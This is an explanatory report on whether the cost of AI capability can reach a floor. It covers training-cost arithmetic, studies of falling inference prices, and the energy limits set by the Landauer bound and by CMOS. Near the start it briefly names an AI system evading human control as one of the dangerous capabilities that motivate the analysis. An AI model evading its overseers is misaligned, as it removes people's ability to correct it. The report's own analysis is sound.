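# How far the cost of AI capability can fall: physical and economic limits

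## What would it mean for AI costs to reach a floor?

The cost of an AI capability is the money needed to obtain a system that performs a task at a chosen level. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) reports that the cost of training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, fell from more than $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021. Nobody knows whether such declines can continue forever. A cost has reached a floor when it will never fall any further. Physics, chip manufacturing, the supply of data and the mathematics of learning could each set such a floor.

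A floor on AI costs matters for safety because some capabilities are dangerous, such as exploiting cybersecurity vulnerabilities, designing biological weapons and evading human control, which Pilz and colleagues mention. If a system with one of these abilities costs billions of dollars, only a few governments and companies can build it, and an agreement among them could cover nearly everyone able to build it. If it costs as much as a laptop, millions of people would have to show restraint. The height of a floor therefore matters as much as its existence, since a floor of ten dollars would offer no protection.

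### Four costs

People use "the cost of AI" to mean at least four different amounts, which can differ by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten).

The largest of these costs is usually that of reaching a capability first. The first developer pays for research staff, data and failed experiments, and has to train with whatever methods and chips exist at the time. *The finances of AI*, a collection of estimates by the research group Epoch AI, puts the compute and infrastructure spending of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. That sum includes serving customers, so it is more than the cost of developing one model, but it indicates the scale at which the developer of a frontier model, one of the most capable models at a given date, now operates.

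Catch-up cost is the cost of training a model to a level another developer has already reached. The latecomer knows the goal is attainable, can often read how others got there, and buys computation later, usually at a lower price. Pilz and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's language model GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million in cloud computing to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic reported matching its performance for a tenth of the price.

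Copying or adapting an existing model is even cheaper. A trained model consists of its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, so anyone with a copy of them can skip the training. Some developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. A thief might also take parameters that a developer hasn't published. Anyone who has the parameters can then fine-tune the model, which means training it a little further on examples of a particular task. A developer without the parameters may still be able to train its own model on a stronger model's outputs, a method called distillation.

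Running a finished open-weight model costs $0.12 to $0.35 per million output tokens on rented hardware in constant use, according to *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* (September 2026) by Ornn, a firm that compiles prices for rented AI chips. A token is a word or a fragment of one. At those rates, a billion tokens, enough text for several thousand books, would cost $120 to $350, and more if the chips stood idle part of the time. Small models need no rented hardware because they can run on a personal laptop, as Scher and Thiergart (2024) note in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

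Which of the four costs limits the spread of a dangerous capability depends on which models already exist. Scher and Thiergart analyze this for an inspectorate deciding which computers to monitor. While no dangerous model exists, creating one requires pre-training, the long first phase of training, which tends to need the most computation and is therefore the easiest to monitor. Once models exist that have broad abilities and lack only the specific dangerous skill, fine-tuning may be enough. If a dangerous model is available for download, the only remaining cost is running it. A high floor under training costs therefore gives protection only until somebody publishes or loses a model, and Pilz and colleagues stress that publication is irreversible.

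### What a training cost consists of

For training, the cost of the computation is a product of two numbers:

training cost = FLOP required × dollars per FLOP

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, and a model's training compute is the total FLOP a developer uses to produce it. Pilz and colleagues describe how investment turns into performance in two steps. An investment of *i* dollars buys *b* = *f*ₕ(*i*) operations, where *f*ₕ represents hardware price-performance, or how much computation a dollar buys. Those operations produce a model with performance *p* = *f*ₐ(*b*), where *f*ₐ represents algorithmic efficiency. Combining the two steps gives *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), and solving for *i* at a fixed *p* gives the cost of reaching that performance.

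Better algorithms reduce the FLOP required, and better data can too. Dollars per FLOP depends on the price of chips, the buildings that house them, energy, and sellers' margins. Energy currently adds less to the total than chips and buildings do. Epoch AI estimates that a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre takes $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate, so five years of operation add only about 12% to the initial cost. Servers make up 60% of the total cost of ownership, and memory accounts for 63% of the cost of the chips' components.

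Gains in algorithms and in chip price-performance multiply, so modest gains in each can greatly reduce cost. In the ImageNet example, Pilz and colleagues report that algorithmic progress halved the computation needed about every nine months, which comes to a factor of 40 over four years. The price-performance of AI chips doubled about every two years, which adds a factor of four over the same period. Together, these imply a 160-fold fall in cost, not far from the 200-fold fall that occurred.

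If the price per FLOP stopped falling, training could still get cheaper for as long as researchers found ways to use fewer FLOPs. The computing bill reaches a floor only when both the price per FLOP and the number of FLOPs do. Training also involves spending on salaries, data and organising the work, and these costs do not fall just because computing costs do. If a training run cost $1,000 in computing and needed a team of ten for a year, salaries would be the expense that kept people from training models.

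Developers can estimate the FLOP required in advance by using scaling laws, regularities that Kaplan and colleagues (2020) and Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) measured in language models. These laws describe how the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text, falls as models and their training datasets grow. In Hoffmann and colleagues' version, the loss is *L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β, where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the number of training tokens, and *E*, *A*, *B*, α and β are constants that the researchers estimated from experiments. As *N* and *D* grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero and the loss approaches *E*, the irreducible term, which reflects the unpredictability of the text itself. If both exponents are 0.3, a round value for illustration, halving the two shrinking terms takes about ten times as many parameters and ten times as much data.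 Training compute grows roughly with the product of *N* and *D*, so compute and its cost rise about a hundredfold.

The irreducible term, *E*, sets a floor under a model's error, not its cost. The law gives a finite number of FLOP for any target loss above *E*, and a better algorithm lowers that number by changing the constants. A given loss also does not translate directly into a capability. Pilz and colleagues distinguish the two because performance on measures such as loss improves continuously with scale, while the ability to solve a real problem may appear abruptly. The computation needed for a capability is therefore harder to predict than the computation needed for a given loss.

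Cheaper training has two effects. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) described them for algorithms that learn from less data, and Pilz and colleagues later applied them to computation. The access effect is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that a given budget buys a better model, so the developers with the largest budgets move ahead while others reach the leaders' previous level. If the cost of matching an existing capability reached a floor, the access effect would end for that capability, but this would not by itself stop the leaders from advancing. They lose their advantage only where performance has a ceiling, as in reading handwritten digits, where programs have exceeded 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

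### Kinds of floor

An absolute floor is a minimum that physics or mathematics sets, whatever the technology. For hardware, the best-known candidate is the Landauer limit, the least heat that erasing one bit of information must release. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher labels as rough, estimates that today's chips perform about six orders of magnitude fewer operations per joule than this limit allows. The limit applies only to operations that erase information, so reversible computing, a design that would avoid erasure, could conceivably go below it. For algorithms, an absolute floor would be the fewest operations with which any method could produce the capability.

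A paradigm floor is the lowest cost one technology can reach. A different technology could go lower, but finding the floor gives little evidence of whether such a technology exists. Nearly all present chips use CMOS, a way of building transistors in silicon, and Forethought cites an Epoch AI estimate that CMOS has room for about a 200-fold improvement in operations per joule. Algorithms may have paradigm floors too, if today's way of training neural networks has a best possible version that another way of learning could beat.

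An economic floor is a minimum set by the cost of factories, energy, materials, data and labour. The energy figures above don't directly measure it, since a chip that uses 200 times less electricity per operation need not be 200 times cheaper to make. Unlike the Landauer limit, an economic floor can move in either direction. It is also easy to confuse with a shortage. *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), by the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, describes how the rent for Nvidia's H100, an AI chip from 2022, rose by almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, when most observers had expected it to fall. Demand for AI agents had surged, memory had become expensive, and server makers had raised their prices by more than their component costs had risen. When supply catches up, it can remove the part of such a rise that comes from sellers' margins, but not the part that comes from the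 cost of producing the chip.

The highest of these floors sets the minimum cost at any given time. If chip manufacturing keeps the price of an operation a thousand times above the physical minimum, the physical limit doesn't affect what anyone pays.

A floor is also different from a slowdown, though the two are easy to confuse in a chart of prices. Suppose two training runs each cost $140 million today. The cost of run A falls more and more slowly, as $140 million divided by one plus the number of years elapsed. It has no floor, so it eventually drops below any given amount. The cost of run B halves every year until it reaches $1 million, where it stays. After seven years, run A costs $17.5 million and run B about $1.1 million. Run A does not become the cheaper of the two until 139 years have passed, so for anyone worried about the next few decades, the cost with a floor is more alarming.

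So how fast costs are falling, or whether the decline is slowing, does not show how close they are to a floor. Forethought similarly argues that progress could slow long before it reaches physical limits, because of diminishing returns, regulation or other causes.

### A reference run

A worked example makes the later arithmetic easier to follow. Suppose that a developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP, the size above which a US executive order of 2023, since revoked, obliged developers to report to the government. Nvidia rates the H100 at about 10¹⁵ operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. Real runs do not keep a chip fully occupied, and at 40% utilisation, a figure that Scher and Thiergart use as an example, each chip does about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second. Then

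10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 2.5 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours.

A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in 29 days, one of 10,000 in a little under ten months, and a single chip in almost 8,000 years. At a rent of $2 per chip-hour, the run costs about $140 million. This example is hypothetical, and it leaves out staff, data, failed attempts and all the other costs of being the first to reach a capability.

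Two dollars an hour was a reasonable rent in late 2025 but is too low for late 2026. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two prices for the same week in October, one from completed rentals and one from advertised rates. Its *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a reading for 28 November. The price can also jump within weeks. In the Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*, 정 (2026) reports that Ornn's H100 price rose from $2.69 to $3.28 in the month to early September.

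| Date | Kind of H100 price | Dollars per chip-hour | Cost of the reference run |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | 1.70 | $120 million |
| March 2026 | One-year contract (SemiAnalysis) | 2.35 | $165 million |
| September 2026 | Cloud rental (정) | 3.28 | $230 million |
| October 2026 | Completed rentals (EconoTimes) | 2.74 | $190 million |
| October 2026 | Median advertised rate (EconoTimes) | 3.53 | $245 million |
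| November 2026 | Implied rental price (EconoTimes) | 2.95 | $205 million |

These prices come from different methods and contract lengths, so the table shows a range better than a trend. About $200 million is a fair round figure for the end of 2026. It is unclear where rents will go next. In late November, EconoTimes recorded a weekly rise for the H100, while The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of supply. The H100 has hardly become cheaper to rent since the first half of 2023, when contracts were $2.70 to $3.40, according to the price history in SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. The November 2026 price is within that range.

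Newer chips do not necessarily lower costs. On 28 November the B200, a later Nvidia model, rented for $9.52 an hour, 3.2 times as much as the H100, but its rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic is only a little over twice as high. It makes training cheaper only where its larger memory or its support for faster, less precise arithmetic compensates for the higher rent.

A $200 million training run would have to become 100,000 times cheaper to cost as much as a $2,000 laptop. Forethought reports room for a 200-fold improvement in the energy efficiency of present chip technology. If the price of an operation fell by the same factor, the run would still cost $1 million, and better algorithms would have to make it another 500 times cheaper.

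## How fast are prices falling, and are they slowing?

Most of the evidence on falling AI costs concerns the price of running finished models, because developers publish what they charge customers. A fall in that price does not imply an equal fall in the cost of training a model. If a model costs $200 million to train and answers two trillion questions, training adds only a hundredth of a cent to the cost of each answer, but a group that had to build the model itself would still have to pay the full $200 million.

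### The cheapest way to reach a fixed score

Developers usually quote a price per million tokens, but models differ in how many tokens they need. A reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, can be cheaper per token and still cost more per question. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) avoids this problem by finding the cheapest way at each date to reach a given score on a benchmark, a standard test. The article summarises a longer Epoch AI report, *The plunging price of thought* (2026), which uses five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games such as chess.

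The lowest price for reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. It fell faster for mathematics problems, at 16- to 19-fold a year, and more slowly for game puzzles, at 7- to 10-fold.

On the GPQA Diamond benchmark, a multiple-choice exam in PhD-level physics, chemistry and biology, OpenAI's o3 scored 75% in January 2025 at an average of $0.30 a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna scored as well for $0.0004 a question, which Roodman and Bye calculate as a 725-fold fall. That is more than 80-fold a year, much faster than the average. Prices do not always fall smoothly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the cost of a given score changed little between 2025 and 2026 and then dropped sharply in mid-2026, according to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast…* (2026).

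Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, found a somewhat slower decline of 5 to 10-fold a year. They collected archived token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 and multiplied them by the number of tokens each model had used on a benchmark, which gives the price of running the whole test. They then fitted the equation

log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × logit(score) + β₂ × time

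where logit(score) is the logarithm of the ratio of right answers to wrong ones. The coefficient β₂ gives the rate at which the price changes while the score stays the same. For their main estimates they kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and price. The price fell 5.3-fold a year on GPQA Diamond, 11.7-fold on a set of competition mathematics problems and 4.7-fold on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing software. The software estimate rests on only 13 data points, and its 90% interval runs from a price rise of almost 50% a year to a 32-fold fall.

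The same data give a rough breakdown of the decline by cause. Anyone can run an open-weight model, so competition should keep its price close to the cost of the hardware. The price of reaching a given GPQA Diamond score with open-weight models fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware of a given performance became about 30% cheaper each year, which accounts for a factor of 1.4. Gundlach and colleagues attribute the remaining factor of about 3.2 to algorithmic progress, in a broad sense that includes better training data and distillation.

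While fixed levels of performance became cheaper, the best available performance became more expensive. The price of running a benchmark's record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the record-holders were larger and wrote out more reasoning. If the price of inference falls tenfold but a slightly better score takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one. Gundlach and colleagues found that about half of the measured progress on GPQA Diamond coincided with higher spending on each test.

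A new capability therefore tends to be expensive to run at first and then become cheap. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* gives this as a reason these high costs might not last.

### The market as a whole

Following the cheapest model shows what a careful buyer could pay. Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, instead measured how list prices changed across the market, using 21,024 posted prices from 86 providers and a capability scale built from 4,605 benchmark scores. The method is a hedonic index, which economists also use for computers. It estimates how price depends on quality, and then how much prices have changed for products of the same quality. Zhu fitted

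log(price per token) = α + β × capability + δₜ

to the data in overlapping windows of 13 months. The term δₜ is the general level of prices in month *t*, after allowing for the capability of the models on sale.

Zhu estimates that the index fell at a log rate of 0.51 a year between January 2025 and July 2026, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. A log rate of *g* means that the price falls by a factor of e^*g* in a year, so 0.51 corresponds to a 1.7-fold fall, or about 40%. Epoch AI's 13-fold fall corresponds to a log rate of about 2.6, five times Zhu's estimate.

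The decline came in steps, as new models entered the market. Half of it occurred in February and September 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano first appeared in the data. Prices of models already on sale fell at a log rate of only 0.07 a year. From January to July 2026, the index rose by 0.05 in Zhu's central estimate, but the interval runs from a fall of 0.19 to a rise of 0.28, so a modest decline is possible.

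Zhu also tried to estimate the price of a completed task and could not show that it had fallen. The intervals are wide enough to include large falls and large rises, so this is weak evidence that the price stayed the same. Zhu had to apply token counts from a single measurement in July or August 2026 to every earlier month. The data cover only 14 of the 87 models that were at some point the cheapest option in Epoch AI's study. Zhu says the per-task series cannot test Epoch AI's result.

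### Why the measurements disagree

If an old model sells for $3 per million tokens and a new one of equal ability enters at 30 cents, the cheapest price for that ability falls tenfold. If the old model stays on sale, a whole-market index based on the geometric mean of the two prices falls roughly threefold, to about 95 cents. An index that tracks each model's own price shows no fall. The cheapest price matters most for the spread of a dangerous capability, because anyone who wants the capability can choose the cheapest model that has it.

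This difference explains only part of the gap. Zhu also tracked the price per token of the cheapest model above two fixed levels of capability, which fell only 1.6-fold a year at the lower level and 2.3-fold at the higher one. Some of the remaining gap may come from measuring price per token instead of per task. If a model needs a tenth as many tokens to answer a question, the answer is ten times cheaper at the same price per token.

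Comparing prices per token can also exaggerate the decline. An earlier Epoch AI study did this and found that prices fell 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level of performance. Gundlach and colleagues found smaller declines, partly because they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use. Their data also start later, which leaves out the market's first years, and end in November 2025, before the sharp falls of mid-2026.

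The choice of models also affects the measured rate. For 56 models with usage records from 2025, a version of Zhu's hedonic index fell sevenfold in a year. When Zhu weighted the models by usage, it fell about 22-fold. These rates are close to Epoch AI's, although they come from one marketplace and one year. They suggest that many listed models are poor value and that customers mostly avoid them.

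Another problem for all the studies is that a model can score above its real ability if test questions leak into its training data. If this contamination is more common among newer and cheaper models, the price of a given score falls faster than the price of the ability it is supposed to measure. Zhu checked nine of the ten benchmarks that anchor the capability scale, and six behaved differently for models released in different years, which is consistent with contamination but does not prove it.

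Removing the six benchmarks barely changed the ranking of models, but it reduced the estimated log rate of price decline from 0.75 to 0.35 under one statistical treatment and from 0.89 to 0.38 under another. This is because a hedonic index depends on how far apart the models are on the scale as well as on their order. In Zhu's main specification, the rate fell from 0.51 to 0.34, a change within the margin of error. Epoch AI and Gundlach et al. also use public benchmarks, so contamination may have inflated their estimates too, though Zhu's results do not show by how much.

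### What the slowing shows

The 13-fold annual fall is an average across performance levels, some newer than others. Roodman and Bye found that the price of a given level falls 66% a quarter at first, or 75-fold a year. Two years later, it falls 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year.

The price of each level falls more slowly as the level ages, but this does not mean that the market as a whole is slowing. Developers keep reaching new levels, and the price of each falls steeply at first. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, a blog post from August 2026, traces one level whose price fell from $1.22 a task in February to $0.022 in under six months. Its data suggest that the decline was accelerating.

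Performance at GPT-3's level has one of the longest price records. GPT-3 scored 44% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects. In November 2021 it cost $60 per million tokens. In the price table from Epoch AI's earlier study, the cheapest model at that level cost 20 cents in December 2023 and 7 cents in October 2024. The price fell about 17-fold a year in the first two years, then at a rate of 3.5-fold a year over the next ten months.

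One would expect such a slowdown near a price floor, but it would also occur without one. Roodman and Bye's two rates of decline, in logarithms, are 1.08 per quarter at the start and 0.39 per quarter after eight quarters. Many curves fit both rates. The table shows three of them for a hypothetical task that costs $1,000 when a model can first do it. In the table, *g* is the log rate of decline per quarter and *t* is the number of quarters since a model could first do the task.

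| How the rate of decline changes | Price after 2 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line to zero: *g* = 1.08 − 0.087*t* | $2.90 | $1.20 | $1.20 | $1.20 |
| Same proportion each quarter: *g* = 1.08 × e^(−0.129*t*) | $4.60 | $0.43 | $0.24 | $0.23 |
| Ever more gradually: *g* = 1.08 ÷ (1 + 0.225*t*) | $7.20 | $0.28 | $0.02 | None |

After five years, the second and third curves still differ by less than a factor of two, although one is approaching a floor and the other has none. Companies have sold access to large language models for only about five years, so the price record is still too short to distinguish the two curves.

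Price declines for old levels of performance may also slow because nobody sells such weak models any more. The cheapest model at GPT-3's level in October 2024 was Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, which scored 75% on MMLU, well above the 44% needed. In Epoch AI's table, it was also the cheapest model at GPT-3.5's level of 65%, so both levels had the same price of 7 cents per million tokens. A weaker model might have been cheaper to run, but few customers would accept much worse answers to save less than 7 cents per million tokens.

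Roodman and Bye suggest that the first company to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, until competition and better technology bring the price down. On the three curves in the table, the price falls 22- to 37-fold in the first year, compared with 4.7-fold a year at the later rate. For vanishing profit margins alone to explain this slowing, about 80 to 90% of the initial price would have to be profit over the cost of running the model.

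Open-weight models provide a partial test of whether shrinking margins explain the price declines, because competition leaves their sellers less margin to lose. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by GPQA Diamond score. Among all models, prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group, a level models had reached most recently, and 1.7-fold a year in the lowest. Prices of open-weight models also fell faster at higher scores, so shrinking margins are probably not the only cause of the difference between groups. They may well be part of it, since *How fast is algorithmic progress in AI inference*, a LessWrong post, reports that prices of openly licensed models fell less, and more evenly across levels of quality, than prices in general.

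The decline of 1.7-fold a year in the lowest band is the closest these data come to showing a floor. Cheaper hardware explains a factor of 1.4, which leaves only about 1.2-fold a year for better algorithms and everything else. Small models may have little left to gain, or developers may have stopped trying to make weak models cheaper. Even this rate, if it continued, would lower the price 200-fold in ten years.

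### Price and cost

A price can change while the cost of running the model stays the same. *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in 2026. The cut might reflect an engineering improvement, a lower profit margin or a decision to sell at a loss, and the price alone is not enough to tell which.

The average price customers pay per token can fall even when no model becomes cheaper, so it can fall in months when Zhu's index of list prices is flat. *The AI boom has a new complication* (Phillips, 2026) describes an index by the data firm Silicon Data that fell from $2.07 per million tokens in late May to less than $1 in October. A second index, from the payments company Ramp, fell 48% from its peak in late February. Price cuts were one cause, but customers had also moved to cheaper models. AI agents,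 which work through long tasks in many steps, also reuse stored text, for which providers charge less. Neither index holds quality constant, so neither measures the price of a capability.

Investors' money could also make progress look faster than it is. In a comment under Roodman and Bye's article, Nils Lehr points out that AI companies have made large losses, so part of the fall in prices may come from subsidizing users. But a subsidy makes prices fall faster than costs only if it covers a growing share of the cost. If customers always paid half the cost, price and cost would fall at the same rate.

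The subsidy would have to grow enormously to explain most of the decline. Prices that fall 13-fold a year fall about 2,200-fold over three years. If costs had fallen only fivefold a year, they would have fallen 125-fold over the same period, so prices that covered the full cost at the start would cover less than 6% of it at the end. Losses that large on every answer seem implausible for a whole industry, but a smaller distortion is quite possible. If prices had gone from covering the full cost to covering half of it, costs would have fallen about 10-fold a year instead of 13-fold.

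Company accounts are of limited use here, because a total such as Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure does not show the cost of answering one question. Prices of open-weight models are a better guide, but the price war Roytburg describes among Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, may have pushed some of those companies' prices below cost. Ornn's estimate for open-weight models measures cost more directly because it starts from chip rental prices, but a single estimate cannot show a trend.

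Whether price or cost matters more depends on how someone gets access to a model. A customer of a commercial service benefits from a price subsidised by the developer's investors for as long as the subsidy lasts. Someone who runs a downloaded or stolen model privately pays for the hardware and electricity without that subsidy.

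## How little energy can a computation use?

Electricity is a small part of the cost of training a model today, but physics sets a clearer minimum for it than for any other part. Current chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. If every operation must release a minimum amount of heat, a run of 10²⁶ operations has a minimum electricity bill, however cheap the chips become.

### Erasing one bit

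The Landauer limit comes from a 1961 paper by Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM. It rests on entropy, a measure of how uncertain the state of a system is. DeBenedictis, Frank and colleagues, in *A Path Toward Ultra-Low-Energy Computing*, write the entropy of a device that holds data as

S = −k Σ pⱼ ln pⱼ

where pⱼ is the probability that the device is in state *j*, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2. Suppose a circuit resets this bit to 0, whatever its earlier value. Only one state is now possible, so the bit's entropy is zero. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy cannot fall, which means that the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. At temperature *T*, that takes an amount of heat

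Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, erasing one bit takes at least about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that minimum, a kilowatt-hour (3.6 million joules) would be enough for about 10²⁷ erasures.

The limit applies only to logically irreversible steps, which are steps whose input can't be worked out from their output. A NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so it loses no information. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three pairs of inputs. With random inputs, the entropy falls from 1.39k to 0.56k, so the gate must release at least 0.82kT of heat, or 3.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

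The loss depends on the inputs as well as on the gate, so the common shorthand "kT ln 2 per operation" can mislead. DeBenedictis and colleagues analyze a simple memory element that learns from a slowly changing environment and needs to change its stored value in only one step out of 10,000. On average it loses about 0.0006k of entropy per step, over a thousand times less than the AND gate.

Experiments support the limit. *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes a one-bit memory made from a single microscopic particle that could sit in either of two neighbouring energy wells. *A friendly guide to exorcising Maxwell's demon* (2025) explains how such a memory works. A particle in the left well stands for 0 and one in the right well for 1, and a high barrier between the wells keeps it in place. To erase the bit, the experimenters lower the barrier and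 bring the particle to the same well whichever side it started on. A fast camera records its path, from which they calculate the heat released. When Bérut and colleagues erased the bit more slowly, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

*High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014) confirmed the value using wells simulated by a feedback system, and *Experimental verification of Landauer's principle in erasure of nanomagnetic memory bits* (Hong, 2014) did the test with tiny magnets, which are closer to real computer memory. Another experiment matters more for whether a minimum exists, because it passed charge through a resistor without erasing any information, and the heat could be much less than kT ln 2, according to *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle* (2019). The minimum therefore applies to erasing information, so a computation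 that erased none would not be subject to it.

### How far CMOS could go

Present chips use far more energy than this. In *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated the maximum energy efficiency CMOS could ever reach. They added the energy needed to switch transistors to the energy needed to charge the wires between them, then checked whether leakage current would change the result. They considered operations on four-bit numbers because low precision uses the least energy and researchers have proposed ways to train neural networks with it.

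A transistor needs an energy barrier to hold a bit. If the barrier were only kT ln 2 high, random thermal motion would keep flipping the bit, so a reliable transistor probably needs a barrier 10 to 100 times that height. Ho and colleagues assume each switch uses 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules. They base the number of switches on a four-bit multiplier with about 300 transistors, a tenth of which switch in a typical step. That gives 30 switches per operation, but control circuits and other overheads could raise the number to 3,000. Using the geometric mean of each range, an operation takes 300 switches and about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules.

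The energy for the wires is

E = C × L × N × V²

where *C* is the capacitance of a metre of wire (how much charge it takes per volt), *L* is the average length of each wire, *N* is the number of wires that an operation charges, and *V* is the voltage. The capacitance of chip wiring has hardly changed in 15 years, though Ho and colleagues allow for a tenfold improvement. They let the average length fall from about 240 nanometres on the H100 to somewhere between 12.5 and 190. *N* has the same range as the number of switches.

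Voltage matters most, because energy is proportional to its square. Chips run at about 0.7 volts, and lowering that to 0.1 volts would cut the energy by a factor of 49. In theory transistors can work at 0.036 volts, but at that voltage a transistor that is on carries only about four times as much current as one that is off, and correcting the resulting errors would probably use more energy than the lower voltage saved. Ho and colleagues therefore assume a range of 0.1 to 0.6 volts. The middle values of all these ranges again give roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ joules per operation.

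Leakage is the current that flows through a transistor even when it is off. If each of the H100's 80 billion transistors leaked as much as some earlier designs did, leakage would use 520 of the chip's 700 watts. Newer transistor shapes leak thousands of times less, and Ho and colleagues leave leakage out of the total.

They then repeatedly drew random values from all the ranges. The geometric mean of the results is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, or about 2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules per operation. This energy is twice the sum of the two middle values above, because the larger of the two energies makes up most of the total in each draw. The standard deviation is 0.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of five in either direction.

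The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule. The CMOS bound for 16-bit operations is 2.9 × 10¹⁴ per joule, about 200 times better. The bound for four-bit operations is about 3,000 times the H100's figure, but a 16-bit operation needs about 16 times as much energy as a four-bit one, because the work of multiplying two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length. In a summary of the work, Ho and colleagues put the remaining room for improvement at 50- to 1,000-fold.

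This bound may still be too optimistic, because the calculation counts only the wires inside the arithmetic unit. Fetching a bit from a memory chip now takes about 5 × 10⁻¹² joules, some 30 times the energy of a 16-bit operation. Chips use each number they fetch many times, which reduces the memory energy per operation but does not eliminate it. On the other hand, Ho and colleagues exclude analogue circuits, optical connections and chips that compute inside their memory, any of which might use less energy.

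Chips have become more energy-efficient since 2023. Nvidia's B200 is a little over twice as fast as the H100 in 16-bit arithmetic and draws about 1,000 watts, so it performs 2.2 × 10¹² operations per joule, about 130 times fewer than the CMOS bound for 16-bit operations. Forethought used a round figure of 10¹³ operations per joule for the chips of early 2025. If those are eight-bit operations, the gap to the corresponding bound is about 120-fold. A reasonable round number for the gap in late 2026 is 100-fold. The energy efficiency of AI chips has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate they would reach the bound in the mid-2040s.

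The next steps in manufacturing look small compared with a factor of 100. In June 2026 IBM presented what it calls a sub-1-nanometre chip process. The name refers to a manufacturing generation, not the size of the transistors. According to *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* (Lee, 2026), the new process is up to 70% more energy-efficient than the one IBM presented in 2021 and could reach the market within five years.

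### A factor of ten or a factor of 200?

Frank and Edwards (2023), researchers at the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, give a much lower figure in *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*. They argue that conventional CMOS is only about a factor of ten from its limit, based on the energy of a logic signal, the pulse of charge that one gate sends to the next. On the chip industry's roadmap, this energy falls by only another factor of two, to about 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules) around 2030. After that, perhaps another factor of four remains before thermal noise starts to cause errors.

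The two estimates differ partly because Ho and colleagues include savings from both better transistors, which reduce the energy of each signal, and better chip designs, which reduce the number of signals an operation needs. The savings from design could be large. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for every 16-bit operation it performs in a clock cycle, whereas a bare 16-bit multiplier might need about 4,800. Even if only a third of the H100's transistors serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is still about ten times the minimum.

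Better design has improved energy efficiency as much as better transistors have. Frank and Edwards compare two supercomputers that led the world, ASCI Red in 1997 and Frontier in 2022. Frontier performs about 42,000 times as many operations per joule, and they attribute a factor of about 200 to better transistors and another 200 to better design. If transistors now improved tenfold and designs twentyfold, chips would reach Ho and colleagues' bound.

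The two groups also disagree about the transistors. Ho and colleagues' central estimate for an entire four-bit operation is about 0.2 femtojoules. Frank and Edwards expect a single signal to use that much energy in 2030, and a multiplication takes dozens of signals. They count a 30- to 40-fold overhead for wiring and other loads on top of the energy in the transistor itself. Ho and colleagues assume that the wires shrink along with the transistors and that the voltage falls much further than the roadmap projects.

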